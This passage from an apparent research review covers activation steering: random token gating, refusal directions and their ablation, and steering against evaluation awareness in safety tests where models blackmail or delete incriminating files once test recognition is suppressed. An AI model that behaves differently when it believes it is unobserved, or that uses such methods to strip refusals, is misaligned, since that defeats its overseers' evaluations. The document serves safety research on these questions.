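On Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95 percent of the toxicity reduction, but emotion steering needed p = 0.7 to keep over 75 percent of its effect. Random gating eventually beat a written prompt in five of the six combinations of model and behaviour, all except sadness on Gemma.

The results for Gemma include the share of generated tokens that the gate actually steered.

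| p | Share of tokens steered | Toxicity reduction | Gain in fear probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.287 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.492 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.706 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.869 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

When p drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the share of steered tokens falls by 43 percent. The toxicity reduction falls by only 10 percent, from 0.263 to 0.237, but the fear gain falls by 57 percent, from 0.251 to 0.108.

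The effect on toxicity appears to saturate as more tokens are steered. A continuation's toxicity score can't fall below zero, so further steering adds nothing once the text is clean. The lower limit on the projection may have a similar effect inside the model. The curve 0.262 × (1 − e^(−5r)), where r is the share of steered tokens, comes within 0.013 of all five toxicity results, which is less than one reported standard deviation. On this curve, steering half the tokens keeps 92 percent of the effect of steering all of them.

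The researchers had tuned α to near saturation, so this kind of result was likely. At that strength, halving the total steering reduces the effect only slightly, whether they steer a random half of the tokens, steer every second token or halve the strength everywhere. High retention at p = 0.5 is therefore weak evidence for random gating, because a weaker constant vector could have done as well.

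Fear is different because its effect had not levelled off. In one of the paper's examples, the unsteered continuation had a fear probability of 0.018 and the steered ones had 0.98. If most continuations score near one extreme or the other, an average gain of 0.251 means about a quarter of them turned fearful and the rest hardly changed. A text may need several steered tokens close together to turn fearful, because unsteered tokens between them could return it to its original subject.

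This would put fear on the lower, convex part of the S-shaped curve that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found for steering strength. A weaker constant vector would probably also lose much of its effect there, and this is where random gating is most likely to outperform it. Random gating could therefore work better for fear, even though it kept less of the full effect than it did for toxicity.

### The cost in fluency

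Perplexity and repetition both rose as the gate steered more tokens. In a November 2026 follow-up, *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma away from toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 25.6 with random gating at p = 0.2, 30.2 at p = 0.5, 39.9 at p = 0.8 and 41.2 with every token steered.

The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average prediction error, which makes it easier to compare with the theory of steering strength than perplexity itself. On that scale, steering 20, 50 and 80 percent of the tokens caused 18, 47 and 94 percent of the damage from steering all of them. The damage grew roughly in proportion to the share of tokens steered.

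A weaker constant vector might do better. If the error grew with the square of the strength, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found for small strengths, halving the strength would cut the error to a quarter, and perplexity would be about 26.6 instead of 30.2. This prediction is rough because the square law may not hold at strengths this large, the theory concerns error on ordinary text rather than the model's own replies, and the reported standard deviation at p = 0.5 was 3.8. Still, a researcher who wants to improve fluency by steering less has some reason to try lowering α before adding a random gate.

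### Trading strength for frequency

*A Coin Flip Per Token* does not include a baseline that steers every token at the constant strength pα. For Gemma at p = 0.5, that strength would be 17.5 for toxicity and 15 for fear. If gating only dilutes the vector, this baseline should reduce toxicity by about 0.24 and raise the probability of fear by about 0.11. The researchers steered every token at a range of strengths when choosing α, so they may already have results near these strengths, but they do not compare them with the gating results.

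Two of their other findings point towards dilution. On both models, the best strength for fear rose as p fell. Raising either p or α also moved the residual stream further from its unsteered state, and they call the two "substitutable routes" to the same change in behaviour. If a higher strength can make up for steering fewer tokens, lowering the strength should have much the same effect as steering fewer tokens. Because the best strength can rise as p falls, holding α fixed puts gating at a disadvantage at low p, particularly for fear. A fair test would tune α separately for each method.

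The substitution can't be exact, because some positions tolerate much more steering than others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports the largest usable multiplier for a difference-in-means vector at different positions. The limit was 3 when the vector acted on all tokens and 5 when it acted on the whole prompt. When it acted on either the last prompt token alone or every output token, the limit was 50 for a Gemma model and 80 for a Llama model. The number of steered positions therefore explains only part of the difference, and steering the prompt seems to be especially disruptive. Two interventions with the same mean dose could have quite different side effects if one concentrates its dose in the prompt.

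### Correcting for the number of steered tokens

Comparing token and block gating at the same p is misleading because block gating steers far fewer tokens. On Gemma at p = 0.5, block gating with a 32-token window steered 13 percent of the generated tokens, while token gating steered 49 percent. This helps explain why token gating usually had the larger effect at equal p.

It is fairer to compare settings that steered similar shares of the tokens. On Gemma, the closest matches steered a little over a quarter of them.

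| Method | p | Share of tokens steered | Toxicity reduction | Gain in fear probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token gate | 0.3 | 0.287 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Block gate, 64 tokens | 0.5 | 0.261 | 0.108 | 0.092 |
| Block gate, 32 tokens | 0.9 | 0.274 | 0.230 | 0.070 |

Token gating no longer does consistently better than block gating. The 32-token block beat it on both behaviours, while the 64-token block beat it on fear but did much worse on toxicity, mainly because its gate left half the texts unsteered.

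For a block gate, the average effect should equal p times the effect on texts whose window is steered, so dividing the results by p estimates the effect on those texts. For toxicity, the estimates are 0.20 to 0.26 with the 32-token window and 0.22 to 0.26 with the 64-token window, close to the 0.263 that token gating achieved by steering 87 percent of the tokens. For fear, they are 0.08 to 0.12 with the shorter window and 0.10 to 0.18 with the longer one, so fear seems to need steering for longer.

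The calculation suggests that removing the random gate and always steering the first 32 tokens would work better for toxicity. This would affect about 30 percent of the text and keep most of the benefit of full steering. Drawing a gate for each text reduces the average amount of steering only by leaving some toxic prompts unsteered, which a user would rarely want.

### Steering only the opening tokens

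Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested a non-random version of this idea. Their method, Prefix Steering, steers only the last token of the prompt or a short run of tokens starting there. They compared it with steering throughout the reply, using four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families. The tasks covered safety, sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem.

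Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave, and it lowered scores on knowledge and mathematics tests less. The effect could also last long after steering stopped. On the formatting tasks, the model reasoned through the problem without steering and still tended to write its answer in the intended form. Full steering gave stronger control in some settings.

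This comparison is more informative than one at a fixed α because Zhu and Zhu varied the strength as well as the number of tokens. On OLMo 3 7B, they plotted safety against general capability for each method at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Prefix Steering had the better trade-off, including against weaker full steering. However, the strengths were a factor of ten apart, so the best strength for a constant vector could easily lie between two of them.

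They also derived a formula for trading positions against strength. Suppose a method adds λv at several positions, and a later token pays attention aᵢ to position i. To have about the same effect on that token through position j alone, the required strength is

β = λ × (Σᵢ aᵢ) / aⱼ

where the sum covers all the steered positions. If the method steers 128 positions at strength 0.1 and all of them receive equal attention, a single position needs a strength of 12.8. If position j receives ten times as much attention as each of the others, it needs only about 1.4. Among the strengths that Zhu and Zhu tested, the predicted one gave the closest match in the output of the attention layer.

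The formula quantifies the trade-off between strength and frequency, but only for one attention computation with everything else held fixed. During generation, steering also changes the words that later tokens attend to. The formula also shows why a random gate can be inefficient: it selects positions regardless of how much attention they will receive.

Another option is to steer every token but reduce the strength over time. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that constant steering could make a model repeat the same word and that decaying the strength reduced this repetition. Zhu and Zhu tested linear decay, exponential decay and two adaptive methods. Several gave stronger control than Prefix Steering in some settings, but none consistently improved both control and capability.

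### Choosing tokens by uncertainty or need

If the choice of token matters, a gate that uses information about the text should beat a random one. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by steering next-token probabilities instead of activations. A second network, the value model, estimates how good the finished reply will be if the model continues with each candidate token. At a steered position, the method multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(βV), where V is the estimated value and β sets the strength, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

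The gate opens when the model is uncertain about its next token, which Hu and colleagues measure by the entropy of its predictions. Skipping positions where the model is already confident loses little, because steering changes the probabilities less there. Suppose a better candidate's βV is 2 higher than its only rival's. If both start at 50 percent, steering raises the better one to 88 percent. If the better one starts at 1 percent, steering raises it only to 7 percent.

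For nearly all the models tested, the best results came from steering between 20 and 80 percent of tokens. Selective steering did not always beat steering every token, however. On Qwen3-4B, it scored higher for helpfulness (11.07 versus 9.70) but lower for safety (15.45 versus 15.95). On Llama-3.2-3B, it scored slightly lower on both.

Hu and colleagues also tried a gate that chose tokens at random. It did worse than the uncertainty gate on both models in that test, so steering fewer tokens does not by itself explain the benefit. When they increased the steering strength β, steering every token sometimes made replies worse, while selective steering could benefit from the increase. This resembles the trade-off in activation steering, but the results may not carry over because the method changes word probabilities and depends on a trained value model.

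The entropy signal did not carry over well when Eshraghi and colleagues used it in *Right Token, Right Time* to decide when to add an activation vector. When only a small share of tokens was steered, it did about as badly as a random gate. One disadvantage was that the vector acts in the middle of the forward pass, before the model predicts the next token, so the gate had to use the uncertainty from the previous step.

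Their two gates measure how far the current activation already extends in the intended direction. The simpler gate steers the tokens whose activations extend least. The other also keeps a running average over roughly the last five tokens and makes steering more likely when those tokens have fallen short. When the smallest shares of tokens were steered, both gates had two to three times the effect of random gating with the same α and number of steered tokens.

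In a test on Gemma with half the tokens steered, random gating reduced toxicity by 0.12 and raised perplexity from 8.4 to 9.8. The gate with a running average reduced toxicity by 0.24 and raised perplexity to 8.6. This gate also uses a random draw, but with a probability that depends on the text. Random gating at a constant probability had the smallest effect and the highest perplexity of the four versions tested. The earlier paper reported a reduction of 0.237 for random gating with the same model, p and strength. The newer test used continuations half as long and a vector built from different examples, so the effect of a random gate seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

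Steering the same number of tokens does not guarantee the same total change, because a token's projection onto the toxicity direction limits how much subtracting that direction can change it. Tokens with projections already near zero hardly change. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) suggests that this could matter, since its toxicity features were inactive on most text, and its conditional method steers only where a feature is clearly active. A random gate steers many tokens that have little toxicity to remove, so part of the better gates' advantage may come from a larger change per steered token.

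### Separating randomness from a lower dose

A direct test needs at least three ways of delivering the same mean dose. At p = 0.5, they would be as follows.

| Method | Tokens steered | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Random gate | Half, drawn afresh for each text | α |
| Regular gate | Every second token | α |
| Weaker constant vector | All | α/2 |

If the random gate, the regular gate and the weaker vector have the same effect on behaviour and the same side effects, random gating only dilutes the vector. If both gates beat the weaker vector by the same amount, steering strongly at intervals is useful, but randomness adds nothing. Only an advantage for the random gate over the regular one would show that randomness helps. Because a regular pattern could coincide with the way the model splits words into tokens, the researcher should also try other regular patterns, such as steering two tokens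 and skipping two.

The test should cover a range of strengths, including some well below saturation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found that the effect of steering rose with strength and then fell. Beyond the peak, any reduction in the total amount of steering can improve the result, so a gate could appear to help only because α was too high.

For each method, the researcher would then plot the change in behaviour against perplexity and a capability score, as Zhu and Zhu did, but vary the steering strength in much smaller steps. The researcher should also record how far each activation moves after the safeguards take effect, and repeat the test without the limits on the projection.

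Fear is a better behaviour for this test than toxicity because its effect had not saturated, but the test needs a large sample. Eshraghi and colleagues had about 700 neutral prompts left for evaluation. If roughly a tenth of the continuations turn fearful, as they did at p = 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about 0.017 with 700 independent continuations each. A difference below about 0.03, nearly a third of the whole effect, would then be hard to tell from noise. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 7,700 continuations per method, or somewhat fewer if the methods use the same prompts and their results are correlated.

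## One direction or several for the same behaviour

Random gating still relies on one direction, but a behaviour might need several, or be easier to control with several at once. Refusal is the best-studied case, because researchers can induce it by adding a direction and suppress it by ablating one.

### Measuring how many directions a behaviour needs

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, published in October 2026, defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably control a behaviour. If that number is t, control should improve, or at least not get worse, as a researcher adds directions up to t, and then level off. With S(k) as the score for k directions, this means

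S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

For both addition and ablation, the score is the share of replies that are coherent and show the intended change. The intended change is refusing under addition and no longer refusing under ablation.

With k directions, addition becomes

h + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ

where each direction has its own strength. Ablation removes the part of h that lies anywhere in the subspace spanned by the directions:

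h − Ph, where P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁺V

The rows of V are the k directions, and ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that still works when some directions are redundant. For perpendicular directions of length 1, the formula subtracts the projection onto each. When directions overlap, the middle factor prevents the formula from subtracting the shared part twice.

Adding several vectors with the same strengths for every prompt is ordinary single-vector steering, because the sum α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ is itself one fixed vector. It can therefore never work better than adding the best single vector, although it may help a researcher find that vector. Ablating several directions, however, is not equivalent to ablating any one direction. So only ablation, or addition with strengths that depend on the prompt, can show that a behaviour needs more than one direction.

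The researchers built subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 200 contrast pairs, using three methods. K-Means sorts the activation differences into k clusters and averages each one, so one cluster gives the ordinary difference-in-means vector and five give an ensemble of five such vectors. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the differences' squared length as possible. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average difference, so it captures how the differences vary around their mean.

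### Safety refusals and refusals on instruction

The safety refusal experiments contrasted harmful with harmless requests, and one direction was enough on both models. Adding it caused nearly as many refusals of harmless requests as adding larger subspaces did, and ablating it suppressed refusals of harmful requests. All three methods found an effective direction on Qwen, but only K-Means and SVD did on Llama. PCA may have failed there because it subtracts the average difference, which is the usual steering vector.

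An ensemble of two, three or five K-Means cluster averages, each with its own tuned strength, worked only slightly better than the single overall average.

The researchers also studied what they call refusal in general contexts, such as a model declining to explain nuclear fusion because it was instructed to refuse everything. They built these subspaces from refusing and cooperative replies to the same harmless questions. Even five dimensions did not control this kind of refusal reliably. On Llama, the effect of addition levelled off after about three K-Means directions, while ablation failed in all four test settings. On Qwen, ablation changed refusals, but removing three or five dimensions made the text less coherent and lowered the score. Ablating a larger subspace removes more of every activation, including parts unrelated to refusal.

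The finding that one direction is enough for safety refusals is more secure than the finding that five are too few for general refusal. A single working direction proves that one can be enough, but there may be a better direction for general refusal that the methods did not find.

The recording position gives one reason to suspect this. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each sequence, which was the end of the request for safety refusals but the end of the finished reply for general refusals. By the end of the reply, the model has already refused, so the activation may reflect a completed refusal more than the decision to refuse. Bodin and colleagues found that changing the recording position alone could greatly change how well a refusal vector worked. An instruction to refuse everything also stays in the context throughout the reply, so suppressing its effect may require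 disrupting the model's ability to follow instructions, which could also explain the loss of coherence.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some kinds concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes, while others concerned requests that were incomplete, were beyond the model's abilities, or assumed the model was human. Each direction was the difference between the average activations on 32 prompts of one kind and on 32 benign prompts.

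On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, and many were between 0.4 and 0.6. Directions built from different samples of the same kind had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise does not explain the spread and more data would not remove it.

The directions still had similar effects on whether the model refused. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The table gives the range of refusal rates for the seven safety and content-policy directions and for the four directions for unclear or impossible requests.

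| Strength on Gemma | Safety directions: harmful refused | Safety directions: benign refused | Other directions: harmful refused | Other directions: benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93–97% | 21–29% | 89–95% | 20–24% |
| 30 | 95–99% | 56–82% | 91–96% | 38–40% |
| 60 | 99–100% | 96–100% | 94–100% | 47–71% |
| 100 | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

All 11 directions had their best overall accuracy at strength 10, between 82.5 and 87 percent, and the safety directions did at least as well as the second group at that strength. At strength 30, the second group looked more selective because it caused far fewer refusals of benign requests. The directions differed mainly in how quickly they moved the model along much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, which a comparison at one fixed strength would have missed.

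The refusal rates without steering, where the trade-off starts, are less certain. The researchers chose the prompts so that the unsteered model had refused half of each set. When they ran Llama again without steering, it refused 44 percent of the harmful prompts and 26 percent of the benign ones. The low over-refusal at strength 10 on Gemma may therefore come partly from generating new replies to prompts that were selected because their original replies were unusual.

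The directions differed more in the reasons the models gave for refusing. On 25 harmful prompts, Gemma's refusals all cited the model's own limitations when it was steered with the direction for humanising requests, and all cited safety or ethics when it was steered with the direction for inappropriate topics. Llama's refusals were more mixed, and safety was the most common reason even with the humanising direction.

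Ablation also showed differences that addition had not. After the researchers ablated a safety direction, Gemma still refused 34 to 45 percent of the unclear or impossible requests it had previously refused, but at most 15 percent of the requests in each safety-related category. Some refusals must therefore depend on components outside that direction.

They also tested directions built from a mixture of all 11 kinds. In their headline result, ablating a mixed direction reversed 70 to 87 percent of refusals, but those figures match the best of several constructions in the detailed results. Directions that drew equally from every kind reversed 35 to 46 percent on average over five random samples. This was far more than the best single-kind direction on Gemma, about the same on Llama, and much less on Qwen. The pooled datasets in *Genesis Steering* showed a similar pattern.

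### Shared and specific parts of a refusal

The 11 kinds of refusal also differed in subject matter, which could have affected their directions. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by using 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set contained a question the model should refuse because it could not know the answer, one it should refuse for safety reasons, and an acceptable version of each.

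The two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most, across three models and their fine-tuned variants. If both directions have length 1, they can be written as

k = a s + b e and r = a s − b e

where k is the knowledge direction, r is the safety direction, s is what they share, and e is what separates them. The shared part a was 0.92 to 0.95, and the separate part b was 0.32 to 0.39. Averaging k and r leaves only the shared part.

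Averaging vectors for different kinds of refusal would suit someone who wanted a general refusal vector, but it would lose information about the reason for refusing. In an example from Son and colleagues, adding the part specific to knowledge made a refusal mention uncertainty, while adding the part specific to safety made it mention safety. When vectors represent different versions of a behaviour, averaging them can therefore remove an intended effect along with the noise.

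A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy. This is better evidence about detecting refusals than about steering them, since the effect of adding either direction varied considerably between model families.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue against the single-direction account. They trained sets of perpendicular directions and found that many combinations of these directions also controlled refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. It contains every direction of the form

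λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with each λ at least zero and not all zero

where the b's are the trained directions. The weights cannot be negative because reversing a direction could oppose the intended effect.

The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, especially in smaller models. A direction drawn at random from a large cone would therefore sometimes work poorly, as can happen when sampling too widely from a fitted subspace.

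They also showed that ablating one direction can change how strongly later layers express another, even when the two are perpendicular, because those layers mix the components of an activation. So they searched for directions that barely affected one another at any layer, and found several that influenced refusal. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together had a larger effect, with diminishing returns. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, and some training methods deliberately create redundant refusal directions. But it took at least four of the directions they found to exceed the effect of a single difference-in-means vector.

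A five-dimensional cone is compatible with a steering dimensionality of 1. The cone's dimension counts how many perpendicular directions can each work, while steering dimensionality counts how many are needed. Suppose g is the unit direction with the largest first-order effect on a behaviour. A unit vector u then has an effect proportional to its cosine with g. For any set of perpendicular unit vectors,

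(g·u₁)² + … + (g·uₘ)² ≤ 1

Five equally effective perpendicular directions therefore each have a cosine of at most 0.45 with g. All five work, but each has less than half the effect of g at the same strength. Combining them could recover g, but g is a single vector, so a researcher who found it directly would gain nothing from the five.

Wollschläger and colleagues also trained a single direction that, at any given rate of over-refusal, led models to refuse more harmful requests than a difference-in-means vector did. The shared trade-off that Joad and colleagues report may therefore be a limit of directions built from averages rather than of single-vector steering.

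### Hundreds of vectors that write code

Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, described a much more extreme case. G-W started with a vector of length 7 that made the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in code when added at layer 8, then used an optimiser to search for other vectors that produced similar activations at layer 16 but were perpendicular to every vector already found. More than 800 of them made the model write code. The residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be perpendicular to one another.

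Averaging the vectors mostly failed. The mean of the first two sometimes produced code and sometimes a refusal. The mean of the first three made the model comply with a harmful request without writing code, and the mean of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal.

The mean vectors probably failed because averaging shortened them. The new vectors each had a length of about 20, and the mean of 20 perpendicular vectors of that length has a length of 20/√20, or about 4.5. Some individual vectors also stopped working when Jacob G-W shortened them to a length of 7. Multiplying the mean of n vectors by √n restored the original length and made the model write code again. Rescaling worked less reliably for some other behaviours. Means of vectors that had produced science problems sometimes made the model comply with harmful requests instead.

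The failed average also shows that the effect is not linear. If it were, the mean would keep the average effect of its members, whatever its length. But the vectors do not seem to act entirely separately, because in the rescaled mean of 20 each contributes a length of only 4.5, below the length at which individual vectors had failed. The optimiser had pushed their effects towards the same result, and these effects may combine in the layers between 8 and 16.

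The ensemble showed no advantage over the original vector, which worked at about a third of the length. The evidence is informal, since the conclusions about behaviour come mainly from reading sample outputs. The experiment is most useful as a warning about strength, because a researcher who tested only the unscaled average would have wrongly concluded that the vectors could not be combined.

### Directions with little effect

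Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a general explanation for why different vectors can act alike. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in an activation into the resulting change in the model's logits. If some vector n has no first-order effect, so that Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv

and adding n to a steering vector changes its direction without changing its first-order effect on the output. When many directions have little effect, many different vectors will do nearly the same thing.

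They tested this on five traits, including politeness and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to a steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they treat as negligible. But two Llama sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 also counted as equivalent by the same standard. Vectors that far apart should have different effects if either is steering strongly, so the steering may have been too weak to reveal a difference.

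Their logit measurements suggest that a perpendicular component can have little effect on the intended trait and still disturb the rest of the output. When the added perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed the next-token logits by 54 to 105 percent as much as the steering vector did. This favours averaging vectors that contain such components over applying them separately.

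### Behaviours that may need more than one direction

Using several directions makes more sense when different prompts need different changes. *Curveball Steering* (2026) provides some evidence that they do for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. Its nonlinear method calculates a separate displacement for each activation. The displacements fell into clusters, with several distinct peaks in their cosine similarity to the overall difference-in-means direction. A fixed vector can't match all of these clusters, even if it is the sum of one vector per cluster, so a researcher would need to choose the direction for each input.

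Over-refusal may be another such behaviour. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that, in the middle layers, substantially more principal components were needed to explain 80 percent of the variance in activations for over-refused requests than for refused harmful requests. A small set of directions might therefore miss part of the behaviour. However, variance also reflects differences in topic and wording, so the number of components does not show how many directions control the refusal.

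## Unrelated and random vectors as controls in tests of evaluation awareness

Researchers can also use several vectors to check a conclusion drawn from one. If a steered model misbehaves, the cause may be the concept the vector is meant to represent, an incidental feature of the sentences used to make it, or the disturbance that steering with any vector causes. Repeating the test with other vectors for the same concept, and with unrelated vectors, helps to tell these causes apart. Safety researchers need such checks when they use steering to find out how a model would behave if it did not recognise that it was being tested.

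### Why evaluators steer against evaluation awareness

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines evaluation awareness as a model recognising that it is being evaluated and changing its behaviour as a result. A model that refuses to delete incriminating files in an obvious test might delete them in real work. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) points out that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real-world consequences.

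One remedy is to make tests more realistic, and AISI has built a tool that simulates real deployment environments. Another is to subtract a vector for "this is a test" and see whether the behaviour changes.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tested steering on a model whose correct behaviour the researchers knew. They had trained it to write Python type hints (notes in code that state a variable's data type) more often in evaluations than in deployment. Steering made the model act as if deployed, even when given a cue it had learned to associate with testing. The researchers built the vector from the original model, so it could not simply encode the habit they had trained in. Nobody knows a commercial model's correct behaviour in advance, so the conclusion depends much more on the controls.

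### Fourteen vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with that model, describes steering with 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four each came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Anthropic pushed activations away from each vector at every token position and left out transcripts that became garbled.

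The main test used 100 synthetic honeypots, scenarios that give the model a chance to act unethically. Anthropic also tested the vectors on two other sets of scenarios. For comparison, the table includes results for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, where the card reports them.

| Test | Unsteered: says it is a test | Unsteered: misaligned | With one vector suppressed: misaligned | Claude Sonnet 4: misaligned |
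|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often, but the effect on its actions varied. For most vectors, the model took misaligned actions on either none of the prompts or 1 to 5 percent of them. A researcher who had tried only one vector could have concluded, depending on which one, that evaluation awareness was hiding some misalignment or that it made no difference.

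The controls were ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the other SAE vectors. They reduced mentions of testing less than the other vectors did and produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence against the idea that any disturbance of that size makes the model misbehave. The controls are less informative about the four prompt-pair vectors, because Anthropic multiplied those by a common coefficient and let their lengths differ, so one of them could have had a larger effect partly because it was longer.

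Sampling noise also matters when the counts are this small. All the vectors were tested on the same prompts, so an exact sign test applies. If the responses to five prompts become misaligned and none change the other way, the test gives p = 0.06, so most of the individual results are compatible with chance. Eight changes give p = 0.008, but that is the best result from 14 attempts, and correcting for this by multiplying by 14 gives 0.11. The pattern across vectors is more convincing. If half of the target vectors had produced some misalignment and none of the ten controls had, randomly assigning the labels "target" and "control" would produce that split only about 1 percent of the time.

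Anthropic repeated the experiment in 50 longer conversations run by an automated auditor. The vectors for "fake or suspicious content" and for fictional scenarios increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. Most of the increase came from the model going along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing goals of its own.

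An earlier snapshot of the same model was more sensitive to suppression. In the honeypot and research-sabotage scenarios, suppressing almost any of the vectors stopped it from mentioning tests, and its misalignment rate on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Claude Sonnet 4's. The final model's good behaviour therefore seems to depend less on recognising tests than the snapshot's did, though Anthropic concludes that it still partly depends on this.

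Some of the effect of steering may be unrelated to evaluation awareness. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning aloud about whether it should. The unsteered model does not usually take misaligned actions without such reasoning. Anthropic suggests that steering may have inclined the model to take whatever actions were available, or may have slightly impaired its reasoning. A vector could also combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing it weakens both. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct.

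As a partial check, Anthropic used the activity of four of the SAE features to predict which of 1,000 unsteered replies from the earlier snapshot were misaligned. Among replies that did not mention a test, the prediction was better than chance but weak. The features may therefore play some part in ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of the variation.

### A book on the top or bottom shelf

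In 2026, AISI's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model released that February. The team tested the model in a scenario where it acts as an agent and has an opportunity to commit blackmail. Besides the usual contrasts between evaluation and deployment, the team tried contrasts unrelated to either. One of these paired "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" with the same sentence ending in "top shelf".

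Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that the shelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector built to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf stopped it and often made the model say it was in a test. The article is an AI-generated news summary of the team's post and gives no rates, so it supports the general pattern better than any exact comparison.

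The reversal is informative because general damage should not depend much on a vector's sign. Let R(α) be the blackmail rate at strength α. A researcher can separate the effect into two parts:

directional part = [R(α) − R(−α)] / 2

symmetric part = [R(α) + R(−α)] / 2 − R(0)

Suppose the rate is 30 percent without steering, 70 percent with steering towards the bottom shelf and zero with steering towards the top. The directional part is then 35 percentage points and the symmetric part is only 5. Damage that made the model careless in both directions would mainly increase the symmetric part. This calculation was less useful for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its misalignment rate started at zero and could only rise.

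A large directional effect suggests that the shelf vector overlaps with something that matters for blackmail. That could be evaluation awareness, since the vector also changed how often GLM-5 said it was in a test. If so, the result would undermine the assumption that a vector affects only what its sentences describe, but awareness could still be what reduces blackmail. Alternatively, the vector might change the model's general manner, which might then affect both its comments about testing and its willingness to blackmail.

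The effect also sometimes changed direction as the steering strength increased, which makes a simple explanation harder and means that a result at one strength may not hold at another. The team monitored scores on mathematics and tool use to make sure that steering did not badly damage the model, but these tests could miss smaller losses of judgement.

Smith also reports that a vector could reduce both mentions of testing and, among the replies that did not mention a test, misaligned actions. A change in which replies fall into that group could produce this result even if awareness and good behaviour are linked. Suppose that 60 of 100 unsteered replies mention a test and none of those involve blackmail, while 20 of the other 40 do. If steering leaves only 20 replies that mention a test, again with no blackmail, and 24 of the other 80 involve blackmail, the rate among replies that do not mention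 a test falls from 50 to 30 percent, but the total number of blackmail cases rises from 20 to 24. Evaluators should therefore also report the rate over all replies.

The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably detect real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. The team also tried vectors meant to make the model treat a test as having a different purpose, such as measuring capability instead of safety. In preliminary results, these had at least as much effect as vectors that suppress awareness of the test.

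### Studies in which random directions did little

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found that random and meaningful directions had sharply different effects. The researchers steered two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen2.5 model with vectors for about 50 behaviours, then had a judge model score 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. They used five strengths for each vector, none of which made the text degenerate. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, which is effectively zero because the experiment could not reliably detect changes below 0.10 to 0.12.

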